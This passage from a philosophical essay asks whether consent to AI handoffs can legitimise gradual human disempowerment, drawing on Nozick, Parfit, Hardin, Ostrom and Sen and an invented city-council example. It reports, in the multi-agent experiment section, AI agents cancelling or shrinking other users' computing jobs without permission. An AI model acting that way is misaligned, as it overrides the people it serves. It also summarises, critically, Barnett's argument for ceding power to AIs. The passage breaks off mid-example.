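# Can individual consent make a collective outcome legitimate? Four philosophical arguments applied to handing decisions to AI

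## What consent can justify, and the case that it is enough

Consent is a person's voluntary and informed permission for something that would otherwise wrong them. A patient who agrees to an operation, for example, cannot complain afterwards that the surgeon cut them. People and firms now also consent to handoffs, in which they let artificial intelligence (AI) systems make decisions they used to make themselves, about health, money, legal disputes and staff. Some writers expect these handoffs to add up to disempowerment, a condition in which people can no longer influence the institutions and decisions that shape their lives. If that happened, and everyone had freely agreed to their own handoffs, would the result be legitimate?

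The serious case that individual consent can make a collective outcome legitimate comes mainly from the libertarian tradition in political philosophy. Reasons for doubt come from Derek Parfit's work on harms too small to notice, the tragedy of the commons, Amartya Sen's paradox about liberty, and Iris Marion Young's account of injustice without a wrongdoer. It is uncertain how far people have handed decisions to AI in practice. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) reserve the word "delegation" for cases where someone takes an AI system's advice into a consequential decision with little checking or thought of their own. They note that most existing studies measure willingness or self-reported use, and do not yet establish widespread delegation in that strong sense.

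### Valid consent and three meanings of "legitimate"

Medical ethics has worked out the conditions of consent in most detail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the person must be capable of deciding, understand what the other party has disclosed, and agree voluntarily. Consent also covers an act only under some description, so a man who lets a physician touch him for a cancer examination has permitted the touching only as part of that examination. Consent is also revocable, so a patient who agreed several times and then changes their mind has withdrawn permission.

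AI makes these conditions harder to meet. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, point out that a voice actor who records samples for audiobooks cannot foresee everything a model might later say in that voice, and that nobody can readily remove one person's data from a trained model. They are writing about personal data. Someone who has handed over a decision can usually cancel the service the next day, but cannot undo the ways other people and institutions have already adjusted to it.

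"Legitimate" can mean that nobody wronged anybody along the way, that the outcome is just, or that those who now hold power have a right to hold it. One of these can be true without the others. For John Rawls, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains, a state may be legitimate and still unjust; for Philip Pettit, a state may impose a just social order in the wrong way and so lack legitimacy. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) gives an everyday example. A careful investor might manage a spendthrift friend's finances fairly and well, but that does not entitle the investor to manage them. Sociologists who follow Max Weber also call a regime legitimate when people believe that it is, but people can be wrong about this, as the public was about Enron.

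### Gradual disempowerment, and a city council

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that step-by-step adoption of AI could disempower humanity without any coordinated seizure of power. They say economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought. A state that depends on its citizens' taxes has reason to keep them productive and cooperative, but would have much less reason if its revenue came from taxing AI profits. Firms and governments would replace people because AI is cheaper or better, and those that refused would lose out to competitors that did. People might stay rich while their share of influence shrank (relative disempowerment), or might struggle to meet basic needs (absolute disempowerment). They base this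 forecast on mechanisms and historical parallels, such as oil states that are less accountable to citizens they hardly tax.

In an invented example, a city has 1,000 residents, and each may let an AI agent handle all their dealings with the city council: objections to building plans, replies to consultations, and disputes over fees. Convenience and influence are measured in points on a single scale. A resident who hands these dealings to an agent gains 5 points from saved time and better letters. But every resident, including that one, loses 0.01 points of influence, because officials who hear from one more agent and one fewer person depend slightly less on what residents think.

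| Residents who hand off | Each of them ends at | Each abstainer ends at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +4.99 | −0.01 |
| 500 | 0 | −5 |
| 999 | −4.99 | −9.99 |
| 1,000 | −5 | – |

If all 1,000 residents hand off, each gains 5 and loses 10, ending at −5. If 999 hand off and one abstains, the abstainer gains nothing but still loses 9.99 from the others' handoffs, ending at −9.99. This is a collective action problem, since each resident does better by handing off, whatever the others do. Suppose that nobody lied, nobody pressured anyone, and every resident may cancel at any time.

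### Just steps from a just start

The classic argument that nothing has gone wrong here comes from Robert Nozick's defense of a minimal state, *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He held that whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just. On this view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* sets out, the justice of a holding depends on how its owner came by it, so a distribution is just if each holding in it is just, however unequal the whole may look.

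Nozick asks readers to suppose that income is distributed in whatever pattern they consider just. A million fans then each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball star Wilt Chamberlain play. Chamberlain is now $250,000 richer, and the distribution no longer fits the pattern. If the fans were entitled to their money, they were surely entitled to give it to him. And if the original distribution and every payment were just, it is hard to say how the result could be unjust. A critic cannot simply reply that the new distribution breaks the pattern, because the dispute is over whether the pattern still has to hold. Bystanders also seem to have no claim to the money, since they had none when it belonged to the fans.

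Nozick never considered anything like the council, but his reasoning applies to it easily. Each resident was entitled to decide how to write to city hall, and no handoff took a neighbour's property or broke a promise. On this view, a city at −5 may be regrettable but is still just. The position has real appeal, since the alternative seems to involve stopping an adult from using a letter-writing service because too many others use it.

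Rawls replied that people earn and hold property under public rules, including taxes announced in advance, so taxing Chamberlain's windfall upsets no expectation he was entitled to. A city could likewise announce in advance that agents may dispute fees but may not answer consultations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds on Nozick's behalf that preferences and opportunities keep changing, so officials who want to maintain a pattern must keep rewriting the rules and will disappoint expectations that the earlier rules created. This objection has some force for AI, which changes quickly, but it counts much more against rewriting the rules often than against having limits at all.

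### Barnett's aristocrats

*The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (Barnett, 2025) defends disempowerment by distinguishing a violent kind from a peaceful one, in which humanity's share of wealth, prestige and decision-making falls, perhaps to a very low level, while people keep their legal rights and live well. Barnett's model is the landowning aristocracy, which owned almost all the capital and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution, but within a century or two had at most a minor role. Many aristocrats still prospered, because most of the new wealth did not come at their expense. Barnett adds, in a discussion under Kulveit's forum post on *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), that everyone else largely gained.

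Barnett thinks that advanced AIs may come to have preferences, and probably experiences, that deserve moral weight, and that it would be arbitrary to deny them freedom because they run on silicon. Barnett compares this to letting children grow up and become powerful. Barnett did not think systems like GPT-4o, a chatbot model of the time, had enough agency to qualify.

Barnett's argument depends little on consent. The words "peaceful" and "lawful" exclude theft and violence, so they bear on whether anyone was wronged. But Barnett thinks the outcome is good because of how people and AIs fare in it, and that AIs may hold power because of the kind of minds they have. If every resident of the city ended at +5 with no influence left, Barnett could welcome that whether or not they had agreed to it. If they ended at −5, the argument would hold only if the AIs gained enough to make up for the loss,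 and the council's letter-writing agents are unlikely to gain that much.

Commenters questioned the analogy. Lukas Finnveden argued that other classes overtook the aristocracy by earning wages, whereas competition among AIs that can be copied endlessly would push their wages down to the cost of running them. Barnett found this plausible but not certain. Ian Turner asked what "lawfully" could mean once people had lost power over courts and the use of force as well. Barnett answered that the law already protects the weak: the rest of society combined could easily kill or rob any individual, yet most people do not live in fear of this. Turner was unconvinced and asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal mechanism to keep humans out of their habitat.

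Turner has the stronger argument so far. A single person is safe among others largely because each of them is also weak and wants the same protection. Far stronger AIs would need a different reason to keep the courts running for people's benefit. They might have one, but Barnett's parallel does not provide it.

### What the buyers agreed to

The Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen challenged Nozick's argument about consent in *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain* (1995). The blog post *Inequality, Freedom, and Power* (2005) quotes the central passages. Cohen argues that one reason to limit what anybody may hold is to stop them from acquiring too much power over others, which makes the fans' quarters look less harmless. A fan who pays to see a game has agreed to the game, but might deplore a society in which Chamberlain can outbid everyone, and might gladly have stayed at home if enough others had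 done so. Nozick says that the shares of people who bought no ticket have not changed. Cohen answers that what a person can do with a share depends on what others hold, so the deal may be against the interests of third parties, including people not yet born.

Both points apply to the council. A resident who signs up has consented under the description "let this agent deal with the council for me", which is a long way from "let the council stop depending on residents". Better information would not close the gap. Suppose the sign-up page displayed the table of results above. Each resident would still have permitted only their own handoff, which accounts for 0.01 of the 10 points they lose. The other 9.99 come from choices that nobody asked them about. (Whether a loss of 0.01, an imperceptible harm, can ground a complaint at all is a separate matter.)

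A defender of the consent view has two replies. The first is that people who hand decisions to AI are badly placed to complain about others who do the same. That seems fair, but it doesn't show that they gave permission, and it doesn't answer the complaint of those who abstain. The second is that abstainers agreed by continuing to live in the city. Nozick would not have accepted this, having written that "tacit consent isn't worth the paper it's not written on". Individual permissions also don't automatically add up to the consent of a city. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) only begins to treat formally the problem of deriving a society's consent from that of its members, and in its model society agrees only on which options to exclude.

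Nozick's own theory raises another problem for the council. It includes a version of John Locke's proviso that those who appropriate things must leave "enough, and as good" for others. As Nozick reads it, people have a complaint if the acquisitions leave them worse off on balance, and the remedy is compensation. Nozick thought that free markets easily meet this condition, since growth tends to make everyone better off. In the city, however, everyone loses. The last abstainer ends at −9.99, and the 999 others, each down 4.99, have no surplus from which to pay compensation. A follower of Nozick can reply that the proviso concerns land and other natural resources, not influence over a council. That is probably the right reading of the text, but the follower would still have to explain why a say in government should get less protection than land.

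Nozick's argument also depends on what counts as a just step. Cohen took him to mean any step free of injustice, and offered a counterexample. A rolling pin accidentally rolls from one cook's kitchen into another's, and the second cook innocently takes it for one lost long ago. Nobody has done wrong, but the rolling pin still belongs to the first cook. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Nozick never meant this, and that a transfer confers ownership only through something like an informed and voluntary dealing between the parties. This reply saves Nozick's principle, but it also means the principle can't justify handoffs. Residents knowingly give their agents errands to run, but they do not give anyone their influence. They lose it as a by-product, much as the first cook lost the rolling pin. So even if nobody did wrong, whoever ends up with that influence, such as officials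 or the firm that runs the agents, cannot claim a right to it based on the residents' consent.

### Giving freedom away

John Stuart Mill raised a different difficulty in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought society should leave adults alone in matters that concern only themselves, but he made an exception for people who sell themselves into slavery. His reason was that we respect such choices for the sake of the chooser's freedom, so a contract that permanently ends that freedom removes the reason to honour it. Earlier, Thomas Hobbes, who defended absolute rule, thought that nobody can give up the right to self-preservation, and Locke thought that no consent could legitimise an authority that suspends natural law. Nozick disagreed with Mill in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, arguing that a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery. But he added that people may choose some things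 for themselves that nobody may choose for another, so his view gives little support to imposing such things on the abstainer.

In *How AI Threatens Human Freedom*, Green, of Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, applies the slavery comparison to dependence on AI. Green calls people who lose their skills to machines "enslaved masters" because they still choose goals but can't reach any of them unaided. Green argues that choosing this voluntarily is no excuse, because we ought to stop someone who is about to sell themselves into slavery. Green also says the choice is not truly voluntary in the sense of informed consent. This objection is weaker than Mill's, because fuller information could in principle meet it.

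The comparison with slavery fits a single handoff badly, since a resident can cancel the agent and a slave cannot leave. It fits the sum of handoffs better, if the sum is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly distinguishes permanent disempowerment from dependence and temporary delegation, because it also requires that no realistic means of restoring human influence remain. Even in that case, nobody signs the contract that Mill would refuse to enforce. Every resident makes a choice they could take back, and any irreversibility would come from all the choices together. Mill's argument is a good reason to make sure the handoffs can be reversed, but it does not show that any particular handoff was beyond a resident's right to make.

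### A right to the power that results

Philosophers have three well-developed theories of what gives a state the right to rule. Stone and Mittelstadt apply each of them to automated decision systems, software that helps decide who gets bail, a job interview or a university place. They accept that many users of these systems, such as insurers, already hold legitimate powers, but they are concerned with new power. For example, when courts adopted COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk defendants pose, its maker Northpointe gained influence over who stays in jail before trial.

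The first theory grounds the right to rule in consent, and Stone and Mittelstadt find that it fails in most high-stakes uses. People cannot agree to a system they do not know about or cannot understand, and their agreement is voluntary only if they have reasonable alternatives, which the poor tend to be the first to lack. Alternatives can also shrink, as in the council. The first resident to hand off could just as well have kept writing letters. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that those who resist get pushed aside, the last resident still writing letters is sending them to an office organized around machines, and agreeing to hand off at that point is much less voluntary.

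Under Rawls's theory of public reason, power is legitimate when its holders exercise it under a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject. The theory suits questions about basic rights, but it gives little help with the detailed choices inside an automated system, such as how many harmless defendants to detain in order to hold one who would reoffend, because reasonable people disagree about those choices.

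Stone and Mittelstadt are cautiously optimistic about democratic authorisation, in which citizens with equal influence decide through their representatives who may use such systems and within what limits, and leave the technical choices to experts. They concede that no democracy fully achieves equal influence, but hold that partial success still confers some legitimacy. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) likewise treats the legitimacy of AI as derived entirely from the people and institutions that deploy it. This creates a problem for the council, because residents would have to authorise the agents, or withdraw that authority, using the same influence over city hall that each handoff reduces.

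## Harms too small to notice: Parfit's argument

When one resident in the council example signs up an AI agent, each neighbour loses 0.01 points of influence, which hardly anyone would notice. In *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) argued that an act can still wrong people when its effect on each of them is that small. If he was right, the consent view faces an early problem, because a resident's consent covers only their own loss, and the defence of the other 999 losses is that each is too small to matter.

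### Five mistakes

The chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics" is about how people work out the good or harm they do when many others are acting too. The first mistake is to credit each person with an equal share of what a group achieves. Suppose four people are on their way to save 100 trapped miners and need no help. A fifth could join them, or could save ten other people elsewhere. Joining would count as saving 20 lives under the equal-share method, which is more than ten. But the four would have saved the miners anyway, so joining them would save no additional lives and leave the ten others to die.

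The second mistake is to consider only the effects of each act alone. If two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, neither gunman makes him worse off given what the other does. Both still act wrongly, because together they kill him. The third is to ignore tiny chances even when the stakes are very high or people take the chance very often. If nuclear engineers ignored every one-in-a-million daily risk of a catastrophic fault, then with enough reactors and parts, a catastrophe would soon happen. The fourth is to ignore very small effects on very many people, and the fifth is to ignore effects that those people cannot perceive.

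### The Harmless Torturers

In Parfit's best-known example, the "Bad Old Days", 1,000 torturers have one victim each. Every victim starts the day in mild pain, and each torturer turns a switch on their own victim's machine 1,000 times. No victim can notice the effect of a single turn, but by the end they are all in severe pain.

The torturers then change their method, so that each presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the 1,000 machines. Every switch still turns 1,000 times and every victim still ends in severe pain, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. If imperceptible effects could never make an act wrong, the torturers would have stopped doing wrong just by changing their method, which Parfit thought was absurd.

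Parfit offered two explanations of why the torturers still act wrongly. One is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, so each torturer adds a little pain to each of 1,000 people, and the total is as large as it was in the Bad Old Days. The other, which does not need that assumption, is that even an act that harms nobody may be wrong because it is, as he wrote, "one of a set of acts that together harm other people". When he applied this to the torturers, he added the condition that each must know the facts and believe that enough others will join in.

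In 1984 Parfit preferred to appeal to the torturers' acts as a set, because this was less controversial. He imagined a day when the victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes, and only one torturer turns up for work and presses the button once. Parfit was inclined to think this single act was wrong, but he knew many people who disagreed. Those people could still accept that torturers who act together do wrong.

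Parfit later changed his mind. In *What We Together Do* (1988), an unfinished draft, he wrote that the mistake had been his own and that the total effect of each single act is enough to explain the wrong. He thought it should not matter whether the machines are already half-primed because other torturers pressed their buttons or because lightning caused a short circuit. For people whose sympathy fails when a harm is spread thinly over many people, he suggested imagining the same total harm falling on one person.

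### One handoff, 999 neighbours

We can try the remedy on the council. One handoff gives its user 5 points and takes 10 from the residents in total, 9.99 of them from people other than the user. Another service might give its user the same 5 points and take the same 0.01 from the user, but take the other 9.99 from one particular neighbour. Most people would think it wrong to sign up without asking that neighbour. If all 1,000 residents signed up, each taking points from a different neighbour, everyone would end at −5, just as they do when the losses are spread out.

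The comparison with torture is weak because the torturers are not among the victims and gain nothing from the torture. Parfit gave closer examples. A fisherman who refuses to limit his catch brings in a little more himself but lowers the total catch by much more. A commuter who drives instead of taking the bus saves some time but might delay a thousand others by two seconds each. Parfit thought these people also act wrongly, even though they are among the victims.

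The verdict also depends on the size of the benefit. If an agent were worth 12 points to each user, a handoff would do more good than harm overall, and each person in a city where everyone handed off would end at +2. Someone who judges each act only by its total effect would then have no objection to handing off, even though a lone abstainer would still end at −9.99. The argument therefore applies only to handoffs that harm other people more than they benefit the user, and an invented example can't show how many real handoffs do so.

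### Who can still complain

Unlike the torturers' victims, the residents agreed to their own handoffs. A defender of the consent view can plausibly say that each of them also accepted some handoffs by others, as a driver accepts other traffic, but not that they accepted all 999. While fewer than 500 residents hand off, each one who does is better off than if nobody had, so a resident could sensibly accept a deal that allowed 400 handoffs. Beyond 500, even those who hand off are worse off than if nobody had, so a resident would have refused a deal that allowed all 1,000.

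Residents who cannot fairly criticise a neighbour for handing decisions to AI can still object that the city has no limit that applies to everyone, themselves included. Similarly, a commuter who drives to work can campaign for bus lanes without hypocrisy.

Abstainers have a stronger complaint, because they gave no permission and got nothing in return. But it is hard to say whom they should complain to, since each neighbour can truthfully reply that their own handoff made the abstainer only 0.01 worse off. Parfit, who expected this reply, thought it plausible that in a small community we have harmed nobody if nobody has a complaint against us. He thought this stops being true once each person can slightly affect thousands or millions of others. This matters for consent because consent works by removing complaints. If many people can together do serious harm without giving anyone a serious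 complaint against any one of them, the lack of such complaints doesn't show that nobody did wrong.

If the city also had 200 children who would one day need the council, each handoff would take another 2 points from them in total, and none of them could have agreed or refused. People born later would be in the same position if officials never went back to depending on residents. They might like the agents and use them freely, but by the time they made that choice, writing to the council themselves would already achieve less.

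### Does a single handoff make any difference?

All of this assumes that each handoff does some harm. A resident might deny this, since one more person signing up will hardly change city hall. Julia Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, raises a similar doubt about Parfit's appeal to sets of acts. She asks why pressing the button belongs to the set of acts that harms the victim if it makes no difference to the victim's pain. Some philosophers answer that the participants share a project, but drivers who pollute a city don't, and neither do residents who each want help with their letters.

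Shelly Kagan (2011) argued that a single act matters because it has a chance of triggering a large effect. If a farm changes its output only in steps of 100 chickens, most purchases have no effect on it. But about one purchase in 100 triggers a change of 100 birds, so the average effect of a purchase is one bird. Suppose the council similarly cuts back public hearings each time another 100 residents hand off, and each cut takes 1 point from each of the 1,000 residents. A resident who does not know the running total has a 1 in 100 chance of triggering a cut, so the average loss from handing off is 10 points, the same as before.

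It is less clear that this works for the torturers. Kagan argued that there must be a threshold even there, because a victim asked about pain says "no" at the start and "yes" at the end, so some answer must differ from the one before it. *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects* (Spiekermann 2014) sets out Nefsky's reply that a victim can consistently say that each setting feels just like the last and also, at some point, start saying that it hurts. If only larger changes in the current affect how the victim feels, a single step has no chance of making a difference, and Kagan's multiplication gives zero. *What Is the Point of Helping?* accepts Nefsky's reply and calls Kagan's approach untenable. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) defends the opposite view, that either many of the acts make very small differences or a few make large ones.

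Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, agreed with Parfit's conclusion but thought he relied too much on pain, since one can damage a person's interests without their feeling it. A resident can lose influence without feeling anything, so Nefsky's point about what victims feel has less force for the council, though it still has some. Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, describes gentrification as a harm with no precise threshold, in which no single affluent newcomer makes things significantly worse for poorer residents. Influence over city hall might fade in the same way.

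Shrader-Frechette also objected that blaming people for a set of acts gives them an easy excuse, because they can say the other acts never happened. About 400,000 American servicemen near nuclear tests between 1951 and 1962 were exposed to fallout. The government denied responsibility, arguing that the further exposures needed to cause injury had not occurred, and courts awarded benefits to only ten men. Shrader-Frechette proposed counting the risk that each act adds, as radiation scientists did when they estimated that one rad, a unit of absorbed radiation, causes about 0.0002 cancers. Under this approach, an AI firm could not excuse selling its own agents by pointing out that few other firms had sold any.

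Spiekermann's own proposal is to look for the smallest groups of acts that together make a noticeable difference. If a victim can feel two extra presses but not one, each press belongs to pairs that the victim can feel. An act then adds to the expected harm if there is some chance that the others in such a group will all act, and some chance that none of them will. A handoff meets this condition while the neighbours are still making up their minds. Once everyone else had handed off for good, the condition would no longer hold, so the last person still writing letters could stop without doing wrong. That seems sensible, and it does not excuse the hundreds who handed off earlier. Spiekermann offers only a sketch, but a single handoff counts morally if any one of these accounts is right about the council.

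Kahn thinks residents' main duty is to work towards an authority that can prevent the harm reliably and fairly. They also have a duty to hold back, but only when serious harm is close and holding back could help. On this view, a resident should press for a rule about agents, but need not always give up their own agent first.

### A test case in universities

Karl de Fine Licht (2025), in *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education*, asks whether a university should ban or heavily restrict its students' use of generative AI because of harms such as carbon emissions and badly paid data work. He examines a single university's policy and leaves aside whether students themselves act wrongly.

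One kind of argument depends on the university's own policy making a difference to these harms. De Fine Licht doubts that it does, because companies train general-purpose models for everybody, and a ban on one campus would not necessarily reduce how often they train them. He adds that training GPT-4 took about as much electricity as 2,000 American households use in a year, in a country with about 145 million homes. The other kind rests on the principle that a university should not take part in harmful practices even if its withdrawal would change nothing. He objects that a university that followed this principle consistently could hardly operate. He recommends ethical guidelines, licensed tools and teaching students to use AI responsibly.

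The point about training is good, but the comparison with 145 million homes comes close to Parfit's fourth mistake. A small part of an enormous total can still be a large harm, and the relevant comparison is with the benefit. The objection to participation arguments is more damaging, especially to Parfit's 1984 appeal to sets of acts, since much of what people buy belongs to some set of acts that harms someone. It does less damage to his later view, which is that we should weigh the harm each act does to others against the good it does. De Fine Licht's main examples do not include loss of influence, so we cannot assume that his conclusion applies to the council.

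### What chatbot conversations can show

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. They used AI classifiers to judge whether a conversation could lead the user to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. On a test set, more than 95% of the AI ratings were within one severity level of a human's.

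Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. When Sharma and colleagues included moderate cases, the combined rate for all three kinds was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but below 1% in those about software. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them. In another 0.018%, they found signs that users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the AI had drafted and then regretting it. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret something may never tell the chatbot. Users also gave the worrying conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so their approval at the time is weak evidence that they would stand by the result later.

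These are effects on the users themselves, so they bear only indirectly on harm to others. In one of the paper's illustrations, which resembles the council example, a busy person asks an AI to draft a public comment on a plan to clear a forest, and the draft misstates their view. If the draft had expressed their view perfectly, the user would have lost nothing by the paper's definition, but every resident could still have lost a little influence. Sharma and colleagues distinguish what they measured from the more permanent loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues predict.

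Safety checks that look for bad outputs or incidents would miss this loss too. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, use the term "trajectory neglect" for underestimating harms that build up over a history of AI use. Investigators can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, but a gradual change in how people or institutions behave leaves no such record and usually has several possible causes. Li and colleagues do not claim to prove that these harms occur, and most of their examples are about one person using a chatbot repeatedly, but their reasoning also covers small effects spread over a large population. An inspector could read every letter that the council's agents sent and find each one accurate and polite. Someone would have to track the council for years to see how often a resident's objection still changed a decision.

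## Free choices with results that everyone likes less: the commons and Sen's paradox

Even if no single handoff wrongs anybody, free choices can lead a group to a result that every member likes less than another they could have had. In the tragedy of the commons, this happens because people overuse something they share. In Amartya Sen's liberal paradox, it can arise simply because people care about each other's choices, even if nobody damages anything.

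### Hardin's pasture

The American ecologist Garrett Hardin made the problem famous in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). He imagined a pasture open to everyone, where each herdsman decides how many cattle to keep. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds but bears only a small part of the damage from overgrazing, which all the herdsmen share. Each therefore has reason to keep adding animals, and eventually the herds ruin the pasture.

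In the council example, too, each resident does 4.99 points better by handing off, yet they all end at −5. People usually know their own interests, as a defender of the consent view might say, so each sign-up is good evidence that a resident would rather hand off than abstain while others do as they please. But it isn't evidence that the resident prefers a city full of agents to a city without any.

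The commons objection depends on the size of the shared loss. Suppose each handoff takes 0.004 points from every resident instead of 0.01. One handoff then lowers the city's total by 4 points and brings its user 5. If everyone hands off, each resident ends up 1 point better off, and the objection no longer applies, because free choice has led to an outcome everyone prefers to the starting point.

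A lone abstainer would still lose 3.996 points, but the others could now make up for it. Each of the other 999 would have 1.004 points. If each gave the abstainer 0.004, the abstainer would be back at 0 and the others would each have exactly 1 point left. That would satisfy Nozick's proviso, although an abstainer who wanted a say in the city, rather than something else of equal value, might refuse the compensation.

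### Agreeing on a rule

Hardin thought appeals to conscience were useless, since herdsmen who held back would only lose out to those who did not. His remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by a majority of the people affected. He compared it to taxes and parking fines, which people dislike but accept because a voluntary system would favour the least scrupulous. The residents could vote to charge 5 points for every handoff. Nobody would then gain by handing off, and everyone would stay at 0.

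The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that users can often make and enforce such rules themselves. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared alpine meadows than they could feed through the winter. The local official who fined rule-breakers kept half of each fine. Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tended to have clear limits on who could use the resource, penalties that started mild, and a way for most users to help change the rules. According to the encyclopedia article *Tragedy of the commons*, she received the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for showing that communities could manage shared resources without regulation from above.

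Ostrom also described communities that failed, and the council would be a hard case. Influence over city hall is harder to see than the number of cows on a pasture, and residents would have to notice they were losing it while they still had enough to pass a rule.

For both Hardin and Ostrom, legitimacy comes from people's agreement on a rule. A resident who votes for the charge has considered the combined effect of everyone's handoffs and accepted a limit on their own. Separate sign-ups can't provide this, however many there are. But a majority can also agree to something oppressive. Hardin's main concern in 1968 was population growth, and he most wanted to end people's freedom to have as many children as they like.

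### Do AI agents make the commons worse?

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, applies the same reasoning to people who use AI output without checking it. In the simplest version, two users each choose whether to check the output when it matters or just accept it. Each does best by accepting while the other checks, and worst by checking alone. Both would prefer both checking to neither checking, but whatever the other does, each does better by accepting, so neither checks.

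Across a large population, errors would then spread unnoticed and people would lose the skill to catch them. Working the way others do also becomes more advantageous as more people do it, so careful people would join in to avoid falling behind. Hila calls this "delegation lock-in". In the model, a persistent minority of careful users could prevent it, as could institutions that require people to disclose their use of AI and show where their claims come from. The model contains no data, and the dilemma follows from how Hila assumes users rank the outcomes. A lawyer who expects a court to fine them for invented citations may rank them differently, because they have good reason to check whatever other lawyers do.

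Experiments with AI agents give some direct evidence. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated four settings where users share something: a computing budget, a queue for adding code to a project, a fully booked clinic, and a group order or booking. It compared teams of agents, one for each user, with a single agent that served everyone. The teams produced worse group outcomes in all four settings. With the shared budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, against 64% for a single agent. In group orders and bookings, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

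Only some of this resembles Hardin's pasture. Several models canceled or shrank other users' computing jobs without permission, about four to seven times per run, but runs with interference usually scored higher. When teams using Claude Sonnet 5 grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. In the group bookings, agents often confirmed an order before another agent's message had reached them. The inactivity and the early confirmations are failures of coordination, which could happen even if nobody gained by acting against the group.

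In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to insist on a same-day appointment for urgent patients, to act on information from relatives, and to book before ending the call. With these instructions, the success rate of the Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the single agent. This fits Ostrom's view that a group can do well without a central manager if its members follow suitable rules. But somebody has to be able to set those rules, and Paliskara and colleagues warn that shared workspaces may have nobody who can do so. In *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, Tapia, Colbert-Kelly and colleagues (2025) modelled an electrical grid and also found that AI could reduce efficiency if enough players used it and nothing constrained their actions.

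Delegation can also improve cooperation. In *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021), each member of a six-person group started with 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, members could pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund fell short of 120, they faced a 90% chance of losing whatever they had left. Of the 12 groups that played for themselves, 67% reached the target. Of the 15 groups whose members each picked a simple programmed agent to play for them, 87% did. Most of those who had delegated still said they would rather play for themselves next time.

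Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, favour the explanation that choosing an agent commits people to a plan, so they cannot react angrily when someone else pays too little. Residents who can cancel their agents at any time have made no such commitment. The lack of commitment may not matter much, since Han and colleagues also report that people kept aiming for the target when they could revise their agents' instructions. They also warn that the gains in these games were very unequal, and that other experiments found that people cheat more when a machine acts for them.

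In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) found that handoffs can benefit bystanders. They had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, with different kinds of AI help. Groups gained significantly only when members could let an AI trade for them. Players who traded without help also gained 21.6% more, because the AI made better offers to everyone. In terms of the council example, each handoff produced a small shared gain. Whether a handoff leaves others better or worse off therefore depends on what people hand over. Both sides can benefit from a better trade offer, but improving a letter to city hall does nothing to keep officials dependent on residents.

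### Sen's theorem

Hardin's remedy relied on majorities, and people often complain that majorities interfere in each person's own business. Sen started from this complaint in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) and proved that even a tiny sphere of personal choice can conflict with what everyone prefers.

Sen, an economist and philosopher, set three conditions for a method of turning people's preferences into a social ranking of outcomes. The method must work whatever preferences people have (condition U, for "unrestricted domain"). If everyone prefers one outcome to another, the social ranking must place it higher (condition P, the Pareto principle). And each person must have at least one pair of outcomes, such as sleeping on their back or on their belly, that the social ranking orders as that person does (condition L, for "liberalism"). Sen proved that no method can meet all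 three conditions and always identify a best outcome, even if only two people have such a personal choice.

An invented example with two neighbours, Ann and Ben, shows why. Suppose nobody loses any influence when either of them hands off. There are three outcomes: only Ann hands off (*a*), only Ben does (*b*), or neither does (*c*). Ann dislikes agents and would prefer that neither of them use one. If one of them must, she would rather do it herself, because she would check the letters and Ben would not. So she ranks the outcomes *c*, *a*, *b*. Ben loves agents and thinks Ann needs one more than he does, because she spends her evenings on complaints. He would still rather use one himself than have neither of them use one, so he ranks the outcomes *a*, *b*, *c*.

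| Condition | What society must prefer |
|---|---|
| Ann decides whether she hands off | *c* to *a* |
| Ben decides whether he hands off | *b* to *c* |
| Ann and Ben both prefer *a* to *b* | *a* to *b* |

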